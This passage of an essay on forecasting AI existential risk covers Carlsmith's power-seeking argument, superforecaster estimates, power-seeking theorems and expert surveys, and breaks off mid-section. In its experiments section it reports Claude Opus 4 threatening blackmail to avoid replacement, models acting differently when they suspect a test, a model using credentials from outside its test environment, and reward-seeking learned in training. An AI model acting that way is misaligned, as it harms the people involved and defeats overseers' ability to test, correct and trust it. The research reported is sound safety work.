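Joseph Carlsmith, who also estimated the brain's computing power, used the two ideas in a complete argument with a date and probabilities. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that confer power, such as science or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. He fears an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation.

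Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The last column gives estimates that superforecasters made later.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
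| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith was least sure how to judge the third premise. Developers select systems for their behaviour without directly controlling their objectives, which makes unintended goals likely. But training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it, and ordinary tests should catch many faults before release. He gave the fourth premise 65 percent because he expected careless developers to deploy such systems anyway and put pressure on the others. For the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that governments might act after a disaster of that size.

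In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He had never treated the number as precise. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 percent, and his own best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. The estimates for each premise are more useful than the total because they show which premises two people disagree about.

In 2026, companies are selling agents and AI is proving famous conjectures, so the first two premises now look close to true. Setting both to 100 percent and leaving the others unchanged raises Carlsmith's original total to 9.9 percent, but the superforecasters' total to only 0.3 percent.

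### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review his report. The superforecasters first worked alone, then used a shared platform to question one another's views, and made final estimates in May 2023. Carlsmith described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

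The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 21 percent. Including the fourth premise brings the totals to 10 percent for them and 14 percent for him, so they thought a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI was nearly as likely as he did. The large gap appears at the fifth premise, where the totals fall to 0.5 and 5.4 percent, because the superforecasters expected people to contain such a disaster.

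Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat but did not adopt the superforecasters' figures. The written reviews had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, where their record is less proven. He also considered the sixth premise largely a question of ethics.

### Can a long chain understate the risk?

When asked directly for the chance that all six premises were true, the superforecasters gave 1 percent, five times the product of their separate answers. Part of that difference is statistical, because multiplying medians does not give the median of each person's product. But critics of long arguments would also expect such a difference.

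Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes the earlier premises are true. People find this hard. Suppose two premises each look 50 percent likely, and both depend on whether an AI's goals are hard to control. If the first turns out true, the second might be 90 percent likely, so the right product is 45 percent. Someone who forgets to adjust the second gets 25 percent. People may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each added premise lowers the product.

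A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Developers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith accepted this and would have added a percentage point or two to his 5 percent estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called 5 percent much too low. His own estimate was above 77 percent, and he thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

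Carlsmith replied in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that treating a claim as a single premise can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He also tried a version with three premises, assigning them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admitted that this was weak reassurance because he already knew his earlier answer. The objection justifies raising the estimate somewhat, but it can't explain the difference between 1 percent and 77 percent. Soares expected governments to respond badly even to clear warnings, and rearranging the premises would not remove that disagreement.

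### Rapid self-improvement

Another argument for catastrophe starts from the speed of progress. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises later versions of this argument for assuming that each improvement makes the next at least as easy. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, some steps in research cannot be hurried, and large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance.

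The assumption matters a great deal. If every round of redesign makes a system 10 percent better, 50 rounds make it 117 times as good. If the gain starts at 10 percent but halves with each round, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent.

Thorstad is right that self-improvement alone does not imply an explosion. Defenders can answer that a rapidly growing number of AI researchers might offset the rising difficulty, as in the economists' growth models. Carlsmith designed his argument to work even if progress is gradual, though faster progress would make his fourth and fifth premises more likely by leaving less time to learn from early failures.

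### From useful power to power-seeking

Recent work has concentrated on the argument about resources and power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The case for catastrophe needs the third claim, but most arguments support only the first.

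Alexander Turner and colleagues had tried to close part of this gap with a theorem in 2021. In a simplified version, a machine can shut down, which leads to one final state, or enter a room with two possible final states or a room with three. If each of the six states is equally likely to be the one it values most, shutting down is best with probability 1/6 and staying on with probability 5/6. Options that keep more possibilities open are better for most assignments of value.

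Thorstad replies by enlarging the shutdown state into a "Dreamland" of 95 connected states, which the machine can never leave and where it harmlessly counts sheep. By the same method of counting states, the machine would now choose Dreamland with probability 95/100. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong because the 95 states are much alike, counting states is a poor guide to what a machine will choose.

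He also objects that the theorem leaves out learning. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the road than to help her, but that doesn't make a decently raised person likely to harm her. This is a strong objection to treating goals as random draws, but it isn't evidence that training will produce good goals, which depends on how well training works.

J. Dmitri Gallow assumed random desires and found only weak biases towards particular choices, and none towards self-preservation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds that the incentive to avoid human interference does not depend on how goals are distributed, but concedes that knowing an incentive's direction without its size is not enough to make a prediction.

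Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the power argument. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of probabilities over outcomes, and proves that agents with unknown goals tend to favour power in this sense. But this definition doesn't rank some pairs of options by power. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets an agent rule out one and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others.

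| Agent | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please may prefer one option and an agent that is hard to please another, so nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals. But most agents would want nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome, unless they already expected to do well or the attempt required giving up a great deal. This gives more reason to worry about a single system far ahead of everyone else than about one among many rivals.

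Tarsney and Thorstad both reviewed Carlsmith's report. Tarsney put the overall risk at 3.5 percent and Thorstad at 0.00002 percent. They differed most on the third premise, to which Tarsney gave 50 percent and Thorstad 0.1 percent. That premise is about what training produces, and researchers can now study training directly.

### Experiments on the premises

Thorstad argued that advanced systems would understand their instructions sensibly, and as evidence he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. But a model that can state a rule may still break it. Lynch and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Agentic Misalignment* by giving models control of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened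 to expose the affair.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the model to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the cases where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was a test. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so these percentages don't measure how often models would use blackmail in actual use. Still, the results show that a model can resist replacement even when no one has told it to value survival.

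*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) listed a model's awareness of whether it is in training or deployment as one precondition of Carlsmith's argument. Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases. If a model had Opus 4's two rates of blackmail and recognized 96 percent of its tests as tests, researchers would measure a rate of about 8 percent, but the rate in situations it believed were real would be 55 percent.

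This makes good results hard to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic may have corrected the fault, or the newer model may be better at noticing tests. These explanations have opposite implications for Carlsmith's third premise.

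Other research examines where goals come from. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. Van der Weij and colleagues (December 2026) proposed a mathematical explanation in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

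The theorists considered random goals, whereas these results concern a goal that a known process tends to produce. They support the claim that training can instil aims nobody intended, but pleasing a grader is not the same as seeking power. A system that wants a high mark on its present task has little reason to take over anything, while one that wants high marks indefinitely has a reason to control whoever gives them. Philosophers had to distinguish these two goals before researchers could test for the difference.

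No experiment can safely give an AI system a real chance to take control of the world, so any conclusion about what it would do with that chance needs an argument that its behaviour in tests would carry over. "Power" also needs a clearer definition. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. They all have absolute power in Tarsney's sense, and nobody has lost any. An AI system could likewise gain power without taking it from people, depending on what the system and the people want.

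The sixth premise, that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is a claim about value. In their first round, the superforecasters gave it probabilities from 0.1 to 100 percent. Carlsmith allows that AI systems may come to deserve moral concern and that sharing power with them could eventually be right. He wants people to make that choice deliberately, while they still can.

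## Forecasters: base rates and scored predictions

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises earned that title by accurately predicting events such as elections and wars, not by studying AI. Anyone who gives weight to their figures assumes that skill at prediction transfers from one subject to another.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock produced much of the evidence for this. Between 1987 and 2003 he collected forecasts from various experts. Kokotajlo (2019) recounts in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that many of the experts did worse than random guessing, and all did worse than simple rules such as extending the current trend.

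From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events less than a year away. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of thousands of volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, and won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best combined forecasts were on the correct side of 50 percent on 86.2 percent of forecasting days. Each year the project gave the title "superforecaster" to its most accurate 2 percent. About 70 percent of them kept the title the next year, compared with the about 2 percent expected from luck alone. The project also gave a random selection of volunteers an hour of training, which improved accuracy in all four years.

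The project also beat a prediction market of professional analysts by 25 to 30 percent, even though the analysts had access to classified information. This is the strongest evidence that forecasting skill can outweigh inside knowledge. But the best forecasters also knew more about politics than the others, so skill and knowledge are not fully separate. The tournament also could not show whether the skill extends to events decades away.

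### From a base rate to a score

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the probability that a new ceasefire will last six months. She chooses a reference class, such as the last 50 ceasefires between neighbouring states, and finds that 30 lasted that long, which gives a base rate of 60 percent. Unusually, foreign peacekeepers are patrolling this border, so she raises her estimate to 70 percent. Two months later, soldiers exchange fire. If such clashes are twice as common in ceasefires that collapse as in those that hold, her odds fall from 70:30 to 70:60, or 54 percent. She then averages her figure with those of two colleagues, 66 and 75, and submits 65 percent.

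IARPA judged forecasts by the Brier score. For each possible outcome, it takes the gap between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. It then squares the gaps and adds them up:

- If the ceasefire holds: (0.65 − 1)² + (0.35 − 0)² = 0.245
- If it collapses: (0.65 − 0)² + (0.35 − 1)² = 0.845

A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and a forecast of 50 percent always gets 0.5. If the ceasefire holds, the three separate forecasts score 0.26 on average, slightly worse than their combined forecast, which scores 0.245. Because the formula squares the gap between forecast and outcome, the average of several forecasts never scores worse than those forecasts do on average.

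The formula also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.42 if she reports that belief and 0.6 if she pretends to be certain. But the formula works poorly for rare events. If a disaster does not happen, a forecast of 3 percent scores 0.0018 and one of 0.38 percent scores 0.00003. Distinguishing two such forecasters would take hundreds of comparable questions, and if humanity died out, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

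### Which past cases resemble AI?

Of the techniques in the project's training, only the use of comparison classes went with significantly better forecasts. For AI catastrophe, the choice of class nearly determines the answer. Laplace's rule turns a record of s events in n cases into a starting probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2), which avoids answers of exactly 0 or 1. The counts of technologies and predictions below are round numbers for illustration:

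| Reference class | Record | Starting probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | 200 technologies, no catastrophe | 0.5% |
| More capable new species | *Homo sapiens* spread, and four of four other kinds of human disappeared | 83% |
| Predictions of doom | 100 predictions, none correct | 1% |

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* makes the case for the first row. People have developed many technologies, and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale the paper considers, so being a technology is not enough to justify a high estimate for AI. But the figure depends on how many technologies are counted. Counting only the 20 most powerful gives 4.5 percent, and counting 1,000 gives 0.1 percent. Nearly all of these technologies were also tools that did nothing until somebody used them, and part of the dispute is whether that will remain true of AI.

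The species comparison has very few cases, and researchers still argue about why other human species disappeared. People also train AI systems and can test them, whereas Neanderthals had no part in designing *Homo sapiens*. Failed prophecies are evidence about the people who make such predictions rather than about machines. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so every such prediction on record would be a failed one, however great the danger had been.

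Freitas-Groff (2023) compared several such classes and got starting probabilities for extinction by AGI before 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no suitable class exists. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for AI. That is a good reason not to treat any of these numbers, even the very low ones, as measurements.

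Base rates are firmer when disasters of every kind are counted together. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade. It puts the rate of events that killed 10 percent at 0.2 percent a year, which implies about a 14 percent chance of at least one between 2022 and 2100.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

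In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters together with specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers to see whether either group could persuade the other. The 169 participants worked in four stages from June to October, refining their individual forecasts and their reasoning in teams, and each team wrote a summary of the main arguments. Outcomes in 2100 will be known too late to award prizes for accuracy, so for the distant questions the organisers rewarded participants who correctly predicted what the others would forecast.

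Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts of extinction and catastrophe from AI, and the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives those from all causes. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event | Superforecasters | Specialists |
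|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |

The groups' forecasts of catastrophe from any cause differed by about a factor of two, and the historical figure of 14 percent fell between them. Their forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100 differed by a factor of eight, and different expectations about the arrival of AGI explain little of that gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants had to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent, which left a sixfold gap.

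Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because no result would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

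The two groups differed in more than training. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about 42 percent of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the specialists also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Accomplished forecasters also disagree about the risk. A comment on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, had given much higher estimates of the risk than the tournament's superforecasters.

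### Scoring the first 38 questions

By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the probabilities each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
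| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were badly wrong about the Olympiad. The superforecasters gave the actual outcome a 2.3 percent chance, for a Brier score of 1.91, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent, for a score of 1.67. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.5.

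Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The specialists had also expected more change in other fields, and they were wrong about those. Their median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 60 times the actual amount, while the superforecasters' was 32 times. The AI specialists may have done better on the AI benchmarks because they understood the technology, or because they shared a general expectation of rapid change that happened to be right for AI, and four benchmarks are too few to tell which.

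Individuals in both groups clearly beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat a program that extended the current trend. The median forecast of all participants was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it also showed no advantage over trend extrapolation. Simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such questions are common, but they give forecasters little chance to show skill.

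The Institute then checked whether the most accurate participants saw the long-run dangers differently from the rest. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the risks by 2100.

This result makes it hard to settle the argument by finding the best forecasters and adopting their estimate of extinction risk. The most accurate quarter of participants still had much the same disagreement. One reason is that the most and least worried participants had largely agreed about the near future, so near-term events could not show which of them was right. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* also largely agree about the near future, so near-term events cannot settle their disagreement either.

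A correlation near zero does not mean that every estimate of extinction is equally good, because all the participants were fairly skilled, which leaves less variation to detect, and 38 questions is a small sample. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and the specialists 9 percent. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to look for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

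### AI systems as forecasters

AI agents can now do much of this work. They search for news, find base rates, make several forecasts and combine them. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters still outperformed the best models on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

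Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed this. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although discussion and updating are central to their method. The Institute itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets, because an earlier model's forecasts almost perfectly matched the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* found that 442 of 527 entrants on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. An entrant with no forecasting skill could therefore have done well on those questions by repeating the price.

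Metaculus runs a test that avoids most of these problems. It asks ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots the same new questions and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, so they typically gave the true outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a gap of only 1.25 points for early 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports 0.26 points for the next round, though either gap could easily be due to chance.

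Individual rankings in this test still slightly favour people, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer. In the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such standings to exhibition results, although he works with one of the AI companies involved. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, though the evidence that it equals them is stronger than the evidence that it beats them.

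Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats this as a good test of whether human ability is a natural ceiling. The scores so far are compatible both with their view and with AI being about to overtake people.

Researchers know much less about other kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts, which might ask for the chance of a recession if a particular party wins an election. About a year before Alexander's article, the Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Causal questions are harder still, because a weak economy might cause the election result instead of following from it. Nobody can rerun an election to check, so the Institute is using a strategy game that researchers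 can replay with one thing changed. There is also little evidence about forecasts of events that are decades away or have no precedent.

Human and AI forecasters also predict progress in AI poorly. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters of both kinds gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI published its proof for one of these problems, Navier–Stokes.

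### A weaker record on politics and culture

Some AI specialists have done better than superforecasters by taking technical trends seriously even when the predictions that followed sounded like science fiction. In December 2026 Nardo argued that this advantage is shrinking, because politics, economics and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and trend lines are a poor guide to them.

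The main case is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. He correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into systems that write notes to themselves and then into agents, and he was close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, which grew less than he had feared, and a separate internet for each ideological camp, which did not happen. He has said he was "probably just wrong" that AI would change people's political views. *AI 2027* has a similar record so far. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

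These cases only partly fit the argument. Several of Kokotajlo's successes were not purely technical. He foresaw that AI companies would earn enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing over $100 million, and that they would shape how their chatbots talk about feelings. Most of his failures were overestimates of AI's power over what people believe, a narrower category than "politics and culture". Kokotajlo was also lead author of both scenarios, so his record may not be typical of people who forecast AI well.

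Expecting less social change would not reliably correct forecasts either, because the June 2026 suspension of foreigners' access to Anthropic's models came earlier than forecasters expected. The suspension also supports Nardo's claim that politics now matters more, because it changed who could use the most advanced models without changing what the models could do.

Political experts should not necessarily take over the forecasting, because the experts Tetlock studied predicted less accurately than simple rules. Superforecasters have their best record in geopolitics, but only over short periods. They are good at questions like whether Washington and Beijing will hold formal talks on AI within six months, but not at questions like how voters will react to the first major disaster caused by AI, which may matter more.

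## How far the fields differ when asked the same questions

Fields can seem to disagree because their members answer different questions. To avoid this problem, two research projects each asked people from several backgrounds the same questions. The projects are not independent checks on each other, because the Forecasting Research Institute took part in both and they share several researchers and the same descriptions of AI progress.

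### Growth forecasts under three scenarios

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents first forecast the American economy with everything considered. They then made conditional forecasts, which assumed that AI had reached one of three levels by the end of 2030:

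- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days. Robot taxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

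An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. Respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly firms would adopt it. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, the AI industry and policy staff 16 percent, the superforecasters 13 percent and the public 18 percent.

| Group | Median forecast of yearly growth, 2045–2049 | Median if AI progress is rapid | Middle half of the group, if rapid |
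|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% to 4.5% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.1% to 10.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.6% to 5.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 3.1% to 7.0% |

Economists and AI staff nearly agree about growth overall. They differ more about the effects of rapid progress, with median forecasts of 3.5 and 5.3 percent growth. An economy doubles in 20 years at the lower rate and in about 13 years at the higher one. But the forecasts vary far more among the AI staff than between the two groups' medians. A quarter of the AI staff expected growth of 3.1 percent or less, and another quarter expected 10 percent or more.

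No group's median came near the 30 percent a year that growth theorists call explosive, even though machines can do most kinds of work in the rapid scenario. The economists mainly cited slow adoption, but also ageing populations, shortages of energy and chips, and political unrest.

### Splitting the disagreement into parts

Cunningham collected economists' published growth estimates, which vary widely, and concluded that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, sceptics and believers in explosive growth would make similar forecasts if they expected the same kind of AI.

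Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, which is the average squared distance from their mean. Suppose someone picks a forecaster I at random, then a scenario R (rapid or not), and finally a growth rate Y from that person's range of possibilities. The variance of Y has four parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])

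E stands for an average, and the upright bar means "given".

Two invented pairs of forecasters show what the parts measure. Ana and Ben disagree only about the pace of AI progress. Both expect 6 percent growth if progress is rapid and 2 percent otherwise, but Ana gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and Ben gives it 60 percent. Carla and Dev disagree only about how rapid progress would affect growth. Both give it a 40 percent chance and expect 2 percent growth otherwise, but if progress is rapid, Carla expects 4 percent and Dev expects 8 percent. All four are also unsure about growth within each scenario, with a variance of 1.

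| Part of the variance, in the order of the formula | Ana and Ben | Carla and Dev | Share for the real economists, growth in 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 1 | 1 | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0 | 1.6 | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.2 | 3.84 | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.64 | 0 | 0.3% |

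Ana expects 2.8 percent growth overall and Ben expects 4.4 percent. Each forecast is 0.8 points from their average, and 0.8² = 0.64. Carla's and Dev's forecasts are each 2 points from their average in a scenario with a 40 percent chance, and 0.4 × 2² = 1.6.

The real economists resemble Carla and Dev. Disagreement about effects accounts for about 50 times as much of the variance as disagreement about pace, and each person's own uncertainty accounts for much more than either. For the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for even more of the variance, at 40 percent among economists and 62 percent among the AI staff.

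Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. These differences hardly affected their growth forecasts because they expected the pace to matter little. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress.

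The method may exaggerate the result because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. The distortion is probably small for the near term. Moving 43 points of probability from moderate to slow, the gap between those two quarters of economists, lowers expected growth by only about 0.26 points, while the middle half of the economists' overall forecasts spans a full point.

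The results for 2050 have a more serious problem, because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only up to the end of 2030. Two economists who assume slow progress until then may expect very different AI in 2045, and the method would again attribute their disagreement to economics. The researchers also acknowledge that their sample may lack people with the most extreme expectations of AI. Cunningham's comparison included such people, so he could still be right about the dispute between Acemoglu and those who expect explosive growth.

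### Fields within the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds of a survey that began in June 2025 and asks the same people new questions about once a month. The participants were 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and about a quarter of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

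The researchers compared the four expert groups on 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly meant faster progress. Of the 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not systematically more sceptical than the staff of AI companies, although people often assume they are. With groups this small, the comparisons could still have missed moderate differences.

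The experts differed more clearly from the public, who expected less progress in 71 percent of the forecasts and more in 21 percent. But with 1,400 members of the public, even small gaps become statistically significant. A randomly chosen expert was only moderately more likely than a randomly chosen member of the public to expect faster progress. Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from the experts in 69 percent of the forecasts and usually expected less progress in the rest.

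In February 2026 the panel answered a shortened version of the growth survey. Karger and colleagues give the medians by field:

| Group | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Yearly growth in 2025–2029, if rapid | Yearly growth in 2045–2049, if rapid | Adults working or seeking work in 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 55% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 50% |
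| AI industry and policy staff | 23% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 52% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 55.8% |

Computer scientists thought rapid AI progress less likely than economists did, but expected it to have larger economic effects, so each group was more cautious than the other about its own subject. Collins and Evans would expect something like this, because people outside a field tend to miss its doubts and complications. But the table compares only 54 economists with 51 computer scientists, and their answers overlap a great deal.

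Two samples from one field can also differ as much as samples from different fields. The median economist gave rapid progress a 10 percent chance in the separate growth survey and a 20 percent chance on the panel. The panel's economists answered later, on average, and the researchers had looked particularly for economists who study AI. Either difference could explain the gap.

### Timelines and catastrophe

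In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. AGI meant a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. News reports could easily misread the 2050 date, because it assumes that AGI will arrive this century. Combining the experts' two medians gives a chance of only about 40 percent by 2050.

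Panel members also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which social media is a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the average rating from people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, roughly halving the gap between the two groups. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

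In the next round, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians:

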